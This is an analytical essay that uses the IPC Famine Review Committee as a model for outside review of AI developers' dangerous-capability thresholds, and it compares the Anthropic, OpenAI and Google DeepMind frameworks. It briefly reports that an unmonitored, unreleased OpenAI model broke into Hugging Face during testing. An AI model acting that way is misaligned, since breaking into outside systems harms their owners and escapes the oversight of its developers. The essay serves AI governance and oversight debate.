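# The IPC Famine Review Committee as a model for judging dangerous AI capabilities

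## How famine and dangerous AI capabilities are judged today

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a scale that sorts hunger into five phases of severity, the worst of which is famine. The partnership of governments, UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that runs the scale is also called the IPC. When evidence from an area points to famine, a small group of outside experts called the Famine Review Committee reviews it and decides whether a famine classification is plausible.

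Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar judgement. Several have written down in advance how capable a model would have to be to be seriously dangerous, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, the company's own executives normally make the final decision on whether a model has reached that point.

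### The hunger scale

The IPC began in Somalia in 2004, where agencies needed a common, evidence-driven scale for deciding where to act. More than 30 countries now use it (IPC, 2024), and a similar system, the Cadre Harmonisé, covers the Sahel and West Africa. The scale is used mainly to allocate money and programmes, so agencies must mean the same thing by "crisis" and "emergency" to be able to compare districts.

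In *What is famine*, Action Against Hunger describes governments, UN agencies, civil society and charities like itself applying the IPC's criteria together to work towards a technical consensus on how severe the situation is.

In Phase 1 (None or Minimal), households can meet their needs for food and other essentials without doing anything unusual or unsustainable. In Phase 2 (Stressed), they have barely enough food and cannot pay for some other essentials without strain, such as running down savings. Phase 3 (Crisis) includes households that have too little food and raised malnutrition, as well as households that get the minimum only by using up the assets they depend on for a living. In Phase 4 (Emergency), households either have large food gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or narrow those gaps only by desperate measures and by selling what they have left. In Phase 5,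 people have tried everything and still face an extreme lack of food. A family can be in Crisis while it is still eating, because the scale also covers what people give up to get food.

Phase 5 is called "Catastrophe" when it describes a household and "Famine" when it describes an area, a distinction that news reports often blur. An area is in Famine only if a large enough share of its households are in Catastrophe and acute malnutrition and deaths have both reached extreme levels. An area can therefore contain many starving families and still not be in Famine, which makes "no famine" a much weaker reassurance than it sounds. The IPC warns that by the time anyone declares a famine, many people will already have died.

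An IPC famine finding starts with a classification by an analysis team, usually a national working group that draws on the partner agencies in the country. The Global Support Unit, the IPC secretariat hosted by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome, convenes the Famine Review Committee if the team finds famine or cannot agree, or if the unit or a partner agency has concerns. The committee's members, who are independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality, review the evidence before the results are released.

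Even then, the IPC only supplies a technical classification and leaves the public declaration of famine to governments and international agencies.

### Famines since 2011

Famine classifications are rare. Those since 2011 fall in three countries and one territory.

| Place | When and where | Who made the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | July 2011, parts of the south, including camps in and near Mogadishu | FAO's food security unit for Somalia and FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network |
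| South Sudan | February 2017, parts of Unity State | The South Sudan analysis team |
| South Sudan | November 2020, four areas of Pibor county | Famine Review Committee |
| Sudan | From July 2024, first in Zamzam displacement camp, North Darfur | Famine Review Committee |
| Gaza | August 2025 | Famine Review Committee |

The 2020 finding was labelled "Famine Likely". The IPC has since replaced that label with "famine with reasonable evidence", which it uses when analysts can show two of the three outcomes (lack of food, malnutrition and death) and infer the third. UNICEF USA reports the Gaza finding as a confirmed famine. By November 2025, Action Against Hunger was listing famine in the Palestinian territories and in more than one region of Sudan.

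War was a factor in every case on the list. It destroys livelihoods, blocks aid, and keeps out the people who would weigh children and count deaths. The IPC's maps for Somalia in 2011 and South Sudan in 2017 have a separate category for areas with inadequate evidence. Famine is often hardest to measure where it is most likely, so a body that waited for complete data would rarely identify a famine.

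The IPC also makes two kinds of statement about the future. A projection classifies the most likely situation in a coming period. The IPC projected famine for Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Palestine in 2024. A "risk of famine" is a weaker statement that famine is a realistic worst case but not the expected one. The IPC does not treat it as a classification or attach population figures to it.

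The prominent warnings of 2026 have been of this weaker kind. In May, *Risk of Famine persists* (2026), a joint release by the World Food Programme, FAO and UNICEF, put nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan in Phase 3 or worse. An IPC alert in October went further, but it still warned only of a growing risk of famine. According to the International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*, child malnutrition in two South Darfur camps had already passed the famine threshold, but one measure past its threshold is not enough to classify a famine.

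Warnings can also become less severe. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), a November update, reports a falling risk among displaced people around the city of Baidoa. Later that month, two UN agencies named Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as the places in gravest danger, according to Schoenthaler's *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (2026).

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

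AI developers have no common scale of this kind. Each writes its own safety framework, a published policy that names capability thresholds and sets out what should happen when a model reaches one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new precautions.

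Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both policies were voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces parts of California's and New York's AI laws and the European Union's AI Act to these company documents.

Three kinds of ability come up again and again, and each has a plain example.

- **Biology.** In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one threshold is a model that gives someone with only basic training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what older tools would have allowed.
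- **Cyber attack.** A model that finds unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems, and builds working attacks on them without a person guiding each step, crosses OpenAI's highest cyber threshold.
- **Automated AI research.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the company's entire research staff, or that bring about a dramatic speed-up in AI progress.

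The danger in the last example is indirect. Anthropic reasons that a model that writes good research code could speed up AI progress and bring on all the other threats before anyone has prepared for them.

The companies set different thresholds. OpenAI has them in all three areas. Anthropic has them for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, but not for cyber attack. The same hacking ability could therefore put a model over a formal threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Somalia's analysts wanted a common scale in 2004 to end this sort of confusion.

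### Who decides inside the companies

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the models in use and whether they have crossed any threshold. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. After reading the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards.

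As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create.

A full outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, and since April 2026 it has been able to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their opinion of it, but they cannot overrule the executives. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for it.

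OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI asks it for a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, much like the famine committee's, so test scores inform the finding but do not settle it. The group may seek independent expert opinion but does not have to. Its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

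The process faced a hard test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and *Path to Astra* made the designation definite, OpenAI's first at that level. OpenAI deserves some credit for going public while still unsure, and with a finding that was against its commercial interest. But it made the finding alone, and outsiders had little to check it against when it came out.

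OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first Astra warning. By then, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The September designation of Astra still cited the Preparedness Framework.

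The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the team behind these assessments, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Google DeepMind works under its own Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version in September 2025, and an update followed in April 2026. The February 2025 version assigned internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, to review any model that came near a threshold. These councils are closer to OpenAI's advisory group than to a panel of outsiders.

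Outside evaluators are nevertheless gaining a larger role. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Their listed tasks do not include deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

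### Could outsiders make the decision?

In the famine system, one group classifies, another checks the classification, and a government or agency makes the declaration. None of them can quietly change the threshold for a single case. An AI developer, by contrast, builds the model, chooses most of the tests, judges the results, decides how to respond and can rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic says in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

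Could a group of outside experts credibly decide that a model has reached a dangerous capability, and what can we learn from the Famine Review Committee's record about setting one up? The committee is a useful case because it has had to make high-stakes findings from poor data and under political pressure.

The comparison has limits. A famine is harm already under way, and people outside the government concerned can sometimes see and measure it. An AI panel would have to reach its finding earlier, before the capability had caused harm. Because the developer controls the product, the panel would also need the developer's permission, or a law, to see most of the evidence.

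## What the Famine Review Committee is and how a review runs

The IPC convenes the Famine Review Committee when needed. Formally, the committee checks a classification that other people have made, rather than ruling on whether famine exists.

### An ad hoc panel with regular members

The committee dates from 2014 and has up to seven members, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*. In a call for new members, the IPC describes it as "an ad hoc specialized committee". Under the terms of reference for the committee's reviews, the IPC identifies the members at the start of each one. They must be leading experts in food security or nutrition who had no part in the analysis they are checking.

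The same people often serve on several reviews. Daniel Maxwell of Tufts University, Nicholas Haan of Singularity University, Peter Hailey of the Centre for Humanitarian Change and Andrew Seal of University College London all reviewed South Sudan in 2020, Yemen in 2022 and Gaza in 2025. This probably makes the findings more consistent, because the same people apply the same standard in each country, but it also makes the system depend on very few people. The IPC has begun to recruit more, and the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) names two new members who joined the Gaza review as part of their induction.

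Members serve part-time. The IPC expects between one and six reviews a year, each taking a member 60 to 80 hours. Six reviews of 80 hours each would take 480 hours, or twelve full working weeks. The IPC plans to pay members for each review, though not for their induction. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* uses the word "voluntary", which is misleading unless it only means that members choose to serve. Members act in a personal capacity and do not represent their employers. As a committee, they deal only with the IPC's Global Programme Manager, who heads the Global Support Unit and also chairs or co-chairs the reviews, which is relevant to their independence.

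In each review, members also recommend ways to prevent or limit famine. They occasionally help the IPC revise its rules for classifying famine, too.

### Endorsing other people's classifications

The IPC Famine Review Committee's task is "to endorse or not endorse Famine classifications" that an analysis team has made or is considering, according to the terms of reference it printed with its Gaza report. Devex writes that the committee "decides whether a hunger crisis meets the famine threshold".

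The terms for an earlier review, which appear in the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Famine Review of the IPC Acute Food Insecurity and Acute Malnutrition Analyses* (2022), gave the task as "to confirm or disprove" famine classifications. The newer wording is more accurate. Experts who read other people's surveys from a distance can rarely disprove a famine, but they can find that the evidence does not support one. (The old wording survives further down in the Gaza terms, in the list of tasks.)

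The 2022 terms also left the final decision and the release of the analysis to Yemen's national working group. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* explains that a working group can adjust its analysis after hearing the committee's conclusions, and that the IPC then publishes both reports. The Gaza terms do not contain the sentence about the final decision. A multi-agency team, rather than a national group, had done the Gaza analysis.

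The committee can still, in effect, veto a famine classification in IPC results. FEWS NET describes the committee's review as mandatory for any such classification. The IPC's famine guidance, which the IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) reprinted in its report on Pibor county in South Sudan, requires the committee to accept the evidence before famine is classified.

The committee's routine job is to check analysts' findings, but in the hardest cases it makes the finding itself. Under the same guidance, analysts who have some evidence of famine, but too little to classify one, can send it to the committee for its own opinion. In Pibor, the national working group had put the whole county in Phase 4, and the committee moved the western part up to Phase 5. In Gaza, the analysts could not reach a conclusion about deaths, so the committee took over that part of the analysis. Devex's description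 fits these cases fairly well.

An AI panel with the same brief would start from the developer's own assessment of its model and accept or reject it. It would need to make its own finding only where the developer's staff could not agree or had overlooked something serious.

### What starts a review

A finding of famine or a deadlock among the analysts can start a review. The Global Support Unit can also call one if it sees evidence above the famine thresholds, and any of the IPC's global partners, such as the World Food Programme or Oxfam, can officially ask for one. The last two routes are a safeguard against a national team that misses a famine or feels unable to name it. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

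The IPC interprets the triggers broadly. In Yemen in 2022, the working group had not found famine anywhere, but it was worried about five districts where some measures were close to the thresholds. The IPC Famine Review Committee reports that the group and the Global Support Unit agreed to get an outside view. The Pibor review grew out of a wider dispute among analysts about how many people were in Catastrophe in six South Sudanese counties. The analysts asked for a quality check on 17 November 2020, and the checking team found Pibor so alarming that it called in the committee two days later, according to the IPC Famine Review Committee.

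Gaza in August 2025 met two of the conditions at once. The analysts could not agree on two areas, and they had projected famine in three. (The terms of reference give a different reason, an assessment of the "risk of Famine" in areas that include Rafah, which the analysts had not covered. Someone seems to have left in text from an earlier review.)

Such a low bar makes sense because five members working 60 to 80 hours each spend 300 to 400 hours in total, which is very little compared with the harm of missing a famine.

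### The preparation team

A review has two stages. In the first, the Global Support Unit assembles senior staff from its own office and the partner agencies, where possible choosing people who did not work on the original analysis. For Gaza, the minimum was two food security officers and one nutrition officer from the partners, plus one of each from the unit. The terms for Yemen required twice as many from the partners.

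The team works from documents and fills in a standard matrix. For each area, the staff assess how reliable and consistent the evidence is and how much confidence the analysis deserves. They list the main problems for the experts to examine. They also decide whether an area needs the experts' review, which is a lot of discretion for staff whose own agencies may have collected some of the data.

The IPC can skip this stage. In spring 2024, FEWS NET submitted its own analysis of northern Gaza, an area the Famine Review Committee had already reviewed twice in the previous five months. The IPC's steering committee waived the preparation, according to the Famine Review Committee's report on that analysis.

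### How the experts test the evidence

In the second stage, the committee members receive the partly completed matrix and all the evidence behind it. The analysis team gives them its worksheets, its population estimates, a map of its classifications for the whole country, records of food aid and every report it used. It also gives them the raw data from the hunger and nutrition surveys, which the terms of reference call "of critical importance" because the experts can then judge the quality of the data for themselves. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, promises outside reviewers a nearly complete copy of the company's own report.

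Members also question the analysts and interview people who know the area. The Yemen review is a good example of how they use all this material.

Abs is a district in north-west Yemen with a front line along its edge and about 180,000 displaced people in camps. Two surveys there had found severe hunger and malnutrition. The IPC Famine Review Committee checked the food survey against other records and found that its sample did not match the district's population well. Only 18% of the people surveyed were displaced, compared with 68% of the district according to UN figures. About 14% had received food aid, but delivery records suggested that 87% of residents had. The survey had probably included too many people who were getting no help, which made hunger look worse than it was.

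The committee then looked at the food consumption score, a measure of how often a household eats different kinds of food. The analysts had counted a score below 28 as "poor", and 84% of households fell in that group. With a cut-off of 21, the figure dropped to 45%. Some countries use the higher cut-off because people there eat a lot of sugar and oil, which raise the score without providing a good diet. But sugar and oil do keep people from starving, so the committee thought the lower cut-off useful for identifying famine. It found the data on how families were coping largely unusable. Among other faults, the survey had counted selling a household's last female animal as an emergency measure even in towns.

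The committee accepted the analysts' estimate that 10% of people in Abs were in Catastrophe, although one hunger index on its own pointed to 25%. It did so by working out whether each source's figures were likely to be too high or too low.

The committee was much more critical of the analysis of two neighbouring districts, Midi and Haradh. Survey teams could not get in, so the analysts had applied the results from Abs, as the IPC manual allows. The committee agreed that they had followed the rules but rejected the result, because war had destroyed most of the livelihoods the three districts once shared and the nutrition survey in Abs had not covered any area of active fighting. A panel on AI would also need the freedom to reject a result that followed the rules but did not make sense, since a company can run every test its framework requires and still choose tests that miss the ability in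 question.

The committee has been less consistent about evidence that arrives during a review. A week after the Yemen review began, Russia invaded Ukraine, which threatened Yemen's wheat supply. The committee judged the projections by what the analysts had known at the time and warned separately that their assumptions might no longer hold. In Pibor, by contrast, new malnutrition screenings came in during the review, and the committee used them to reach its finding. In Gaza, it looked at data from the first half of August, after the analysts had finished, and the analysts agreed to extend their classification period to 15 August. Using new data makes it harder to separate checking an analysis from redoing it, but it is the better choice when conditions are changing by the week.

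### How long a review takes

The IPC Famine Review Committee's report on Gaza includes a timetable of the review. The committee received the analysts' work on 4 August 2025, the day they finished it. The preparation team handed over its matrix on 8 August. On 19 August the committee held calls with that team and with the agencies that took part in the analysis. The next day it presented the results to the leaders of the aid operation and to the IPC's steering committee. The IPC published the report on 22 August.

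The Somalia review took 18 days, within the two to three weeks that FEWS NET gives as typical. Other reviews have taken longer. The dates for Somalia come from the Feinstein International Center's *Dan Maxwell and Famine Review Committee Activated on Somalia* (2022).

| Review | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 2022 | 17 February | 13 March | 24 days |
| Somalia, 2022 | 5 August | 1 September | 27 days |
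| Gaza, 2025 | 4 August | 22 August | 18 days |

Skipping the preparation stage does not seem to save much time. In 2024 the committee received the FEWS NET analysis of northern Gaza on 10 May and gave its verdict 29 days later, on 8 June, according to *Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024), a brief from FDD, an advocacy think tank in Washington.

Even 18 days is a long time in a famine. The IPC's famine threshold is two deaths a day for every 10,000 people. At that rate, an area with half a million inhabitants would lose 1,800 people while the experts worked. For AI, a few weeks might be tolerable if the developer held the model back in the meantime. OpenAI took about that long in 2026 to confirm its provisional warning about Astra.

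### What the committee publishes

The IPC publishes the committee's report on its website. In the Gaza report, the committee lists its members and their employers, explains its reasoning at length and names most of its sources. A table sets the analysts' classification of each area beside the committee's conclusion, so readers can see where the two differ. An annex covers the checks on the data, including food scores that the Global Support Unit and the committee had recalculated from the raw survey files. The NYC Food Policy Center argues that naming the people who take part in such decisions leaves a record that others can trace.

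The committee does not publish its conversations with informants or any evidence it received in confidence, and it treats the analysis team's documents as confidential. In the Gaza report, the three main sources on food appear only as Source 1, Source 2 and Source 3. The annex describes how each one worked. Source 1, for example, was a telephone survey that completed interviews with 1,004 households. Readers can judge the methods, but they cannot tell from the report who did the work or repeat the calculations. A similar arrangement could suit AI tests whose details would be dangerous to publish, such as those on biological weapons.

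Readers also cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The terms of reference contain no voting procedure, and the tables give one conclusion for each area.

### Plausible, not plausible or not classified

According to the IPC, the committee's main function is to decide whether an analysis team's results are "plausible or not". Calling a result plausible is a weaker claim than calling it true, because it means that the evidence reasonably supports the classification but might support another one just as well. For Abs, the committee accepted the analysts' projection that malnutrition would reach the most extreme level in the second half of 2022, but added that the level below would be equally plausible.

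Many of the committee's reviews end without a famine finding, which matters because a panel that almost always found famine would be of little use as a check. *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025), a list of the committee's cases by the World Peace Foundation at Tufts University, has four entries for South Sudan between February 2016 and May 2017, only one of which is a famine. The committee reviewed Gaza four times from December 2023 before it first found famine there in August 2025.

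The best-known refusal came in June 2024, when the committee found that FEWS NET's conclusion of famine in northern Gaza was not plausible. FDD reported this under the headline "Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza". The headline is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the danger had passed. The committee accepted that inference is normal in IPC work and objected to the limits of the evidence in this case. It also pointed to the intensity of the fighting as an important driver of famine risk. An earlier edition of the World Peace Foundation's list, *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024), has the entry "Risk of Famine" for the whole of Gaza that month.

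When the evidence is too thin to support any phase, the committee advises against classifying the area. In Pibor, the main survey had covered only the west of the county, where about three-quarters of the people lived. The committee therefore split the county, found famine in the west and left the east unclassified, but warned of a risk of famine in two of its four areas. In August 2025 it judged conditions in North Gaza to be at least as bad as in neighbouring Gaza Governorate, where it had just found famine. It still recommended no classification, because it knew too little about the people who remained in North Gaza.

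The same thing happened in Sudan that autumn. The committee confirmed famine in the besieged town of Kadugli. The IPC's *Sudan* (2025) described conditions in Dilling, also besieged, as similar, but Dilling got no classification because there were no data.

This verdict keeps the committee from making claims it cannot support, but people who glance at the map may mistake a blank area for a safe one. The committee therefore describes in words how bad it believes things are, even where it cannot assign a phase. OpenAI was in a similar position with its first warning about Astra, and it chose to act as though the model might have crossed the threshold. An AI panel would also need a verdict for such cases, along with a rule that a lack of evidence does not clear a model for release.

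## Where the line is drawn

A panel can only refuse to classify for lack of evidence if someone has already written down what evidence a classification needs. For famine, the IPC has done this with three cut-offs. An area is in Famine when all of them hold at once:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day, or four in every 10,000 children under five, from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

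In a town of 100,000 people, the general cut-off for deaths is 20 a day, or about 600 a month. People killed by bombs or bullets do not count towards it. The 30% cut-off applies to surveys that compare children's weight with their height. A quicker measure, mid-upper arm circumference (MUAC), has its own cut-off, which was disputed in Gaza.

Each of the three measures can mislead on its own. Families who hope for aid may overstate their hunger, and a survey may reach the wrong families, as the one in Abs probably did. Measles or cholera can make children thin and kill them even where there is enough food. When hunger, malnutrition and deaths are all extreme in the same place, a food shortage is by far the most likely cause.

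The IPC also uses the 20% figure in its maps, which show each area in the worst phase that affects at least 20% of its people. If 19% of an area's households were starving and the rest were in Emergency, the map would show Emergency.

### Grades of evidence and warnings about the future

Analysts can rarely measure all three outcomes well in a war zone. The IPC therefore has two grades of famine classification and two ways to describe a famine that has not happened yet.

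| Label | What analysts must show | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear and compelling evidence on all three outcomes | A Phase 5 classification, which governments and agencies can use to declare a famine |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence that two cut-offs have been reached, and a reasoned judgement that the third probably has | The same |
| Projected famine | Famine is the most likely situation in a stated future period | A Phase 5 classification for that period, with population figures |
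| Risk of famine | Famine has a realistic chance of occurring if things go worse than expected | A public warning, with no phase and no population figures |

Solid and reasonable evidence differ only in how sure the analysts are, not in how severe the famine is. Reasonable evidence, the lower grade, lets them classify a famine without a full count of deaths, but they still have to judge from the wider evidence that the death rate has probably reached two per 10,000.

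A projection of famine and a risk of famine differ in likelihood. If analysts expect rains poor enough to push a district into famine, they would project famine. If they think the district will probably avoid famine unless fighting also closes the road to the market, and such fighting is a realistic possibility, they would report a risk of famine.

### Malnutrition above the famine level in Darfur

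These rules leave some places with extreme hunger without a famine classification. In October 2026 the IPC reported on a survey of two camps for displaced people in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur, which found acute malnutrition in 38% of children in one camp and 30.8% in the other. Hunger was severe and death rates were high. In Nyala, also in South Darfur, 11% of children seeking nutrition help in August needed treatment for severe acute malnutrition, the most dangerous form, up from 5% in January.

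The Famine Review Committee concluded that it had too little survey data for a full analysis, though it called the situation "a humanitarian catastrophe, already of historic proportions". Even the lower grade of famine classification needs clear evidence on a second outcome, and describing the death rate as "high" is not enough because the cut-off is a number. The IRC said child deaths in the camps were at emergency levels. Aid agencies commonly use that phrase for two deaths a day per 10,000 young children, which is half the famine cut-off.

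Acute malnutrition passes the famine level of 30% much more often than the IPC classifies a famine. Surveys in the first seven months of 2025 found rates around or above 30% in four localities in Greater Darfur, according to a summary on ReliefWeb. In February 2026, the IPC alert *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* reported rates of 34% in Kernoi and 52.9% in Um Baru.

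More than half the young children in Um Baru were acutely malnourished, and it is hard to imagine that happening without a famine. The IPC's alert was a warning based on the latest data. TimesLIVE's *Malnutrition reaches famine levels in two more areas of Sudan's North Darfur* (2026) points out that it was not a formal famine classification, so it left open whether there was a famine.

The same alert gives a lower malnutrition rate, 19.7%, for the nearby locality of At Tine. The IPC cautioned that the rate might already be higher in parts of the locality. An average over a large area can hide a camp far past the cut-off, so the choice of boundaries affects the result. AI tests have the same problem, since a model with a mediocre average across a hundred hacking tasks may still be very good at the few that matter most.

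An AI panel would sometimes have one alarming result and little other evidence. In Darfur, the IPC published the alarming number quickly and left the classification open, which seems better than staying silent or loosening the criteria so that the result qualifies.

### A warning withdrawn in Baidoa

In September 2026 the IPC reported a risk of famine among displaced people in Baidoa, a city in southern Somalia. It projected that nearly 26,000 of them would likely be in Catastrophe from October to December. It considered famine a realistic danger only in a worse scenario than the one it projected, in which El Niño brought more severe flooding and drove more people from their homes.

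By November the severe floods had not come, and the IPC withdrew the warning. It had also gathered new data since August on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement. Even so, it kept Baidoa's displaced people in Phase 4 through December. Its estimate of the number of people in Crisis or worse across Somalia fell from 5.4 million to 5.3 million.

None of this makes the September warning a mistake. Many warnings of this kind should not be followed by famine. If all of them were, the IPC would probably be issuing them too late. One withdrawn warning is also little evidence of how well the IPC judges these risks. Assessing that would require a record of many warnings and what followed each. In Sudan, by contrast, the IPC found in October that admissions for severe malnutrition had risen sharply in several areas where it had reported a risk of famine in May.

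The Baidoa warning was useful partly because it was specific. The IPC named the event that might cause a famine and the months in which it might happen, so it could check the warning later. A company that warns only that its future models "could" be dangerous gives outsiders nothing similar to check.

### A cut-off made for rural Africa

L. H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, criticizes the cut-off for deaths in the famine criteria. Lumey argues that the IPC developed it for rural Africa and "not middle-income urban populations", as quoted by Columbia Mailman School.

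*Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter by de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, compares how much death rates in different places would have to rise to reach the famine cut-off. Before October 2023, Gaza had fewer than 0.1 deaths per 10,000 people per day, so deaths from causes other than violence would have to rise more than twentyfold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, where the normal death rate is about three times as high, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough.

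They find a similar problem with the cut-off for young children. During the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, infant deaths in the big cities rose to four times their pre-war level, and deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold. Even so, daily deaths were only about 3.4 per 10,000 infants and 0.5 per 10,000 children aged one to four. Both rates are below the IPC's cut-off of four per 10,000, so one of the best-documented famines in Europe would not have met this criterion.

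Deaths also come late in a famine. In the occupied western Netherlands, rations fell below 1,500 calories a day three months before deaths rose. De Zwarte and colleagues want the IPC to use earlier signs, such as the weight of newborn babies. Dutch babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy were about 300 grams lighter than those born before the famine.

The point about timing is hard to answer. The lower grade of evidence only partly deals with it, because even an inferred death rate has to reach the fixed cut-off.

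The argument about baselines is harder to settle. If the IPC defined famine everywhere as a sixfold rise in the death rate, the threshold in Gaza would fall to about 0.6 deaths a day per 10,000 people, less than a third of the threshold in Somalia. The same death rate could then count as famine in a healthier population but not in a poorer one. De Zwarte and colleagues do not propose a particular multiple, and their case for adding early signs is stronger than any case for replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one.

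### How AI companies word their thresholds

AI companies have mostly chosen relative thresholds, few of which contain a number. The table gives short extracts from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI's framework has two levels in each area, and the table gives the lower one, High. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its framework, and Google DeepMind has issued an update to its own.

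| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber attack | No threshold | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause extra harm at severe scale |
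| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or brings "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | Is worth as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

There is no agreed measure for "significantly", "meaningful", "sufficient", "severe" or "reasonably hardened". Suppose 20 out of 100 biology students can complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, and 35 out of 100 can with a model's help. Two experts could both read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether that help is significant or modest.

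The IPC also uses vague terms, such as "extreme", "clear and compelling" and "realistic chance". But it defines "extreme" malnutrition with a number, so experts who disagree about a famine mostly argue about whether the data are right. With an AI threshold, experts may have the same data and disagree about what the threshold means.

Anthropic comes closer to a measure in a separate threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which it revised in May 2026. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that "few" means something like hundreds of people, that the team might have millions of dollars, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These examples help, but Anthropic does not set a test result that would determine whether a model has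 reached the threshold.

Relative thresholds also need a baseline, and the baselines are getting old. For the new weapons, Anthropic compares what people can do with its model to what they could do with the best AI of 2023. OpenAI measures its models' help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and their help with research against how its staff worked in 2024. Each year it gets harder to find people who still work that way, so evaluators increasingly have to estimate the baseline.

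Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It also warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI-research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

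The current version of that threshold is the most exact of Anthropic's thresholds. "Dramatic acceleration" means that AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would make an 81-fold gain in a single year.

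The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and not to more staff or chips. Finally, the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic needed several attempts to reach even this wording. Readers of the February 2026 version could not tell whether it meant twice the progress or twice the output per researcher, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. A laboratory whose researchers each get twice as much done does not necessarily advance twice as fast.

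One sign of Critical, OpenAI's highest level, is that the company improves its models by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A laboratory that tripled its speed could cross Anthropic's line without reaching Critical.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic applied its AI-research threshold in November 2026, in the documents it filed with US regulators before a planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage.

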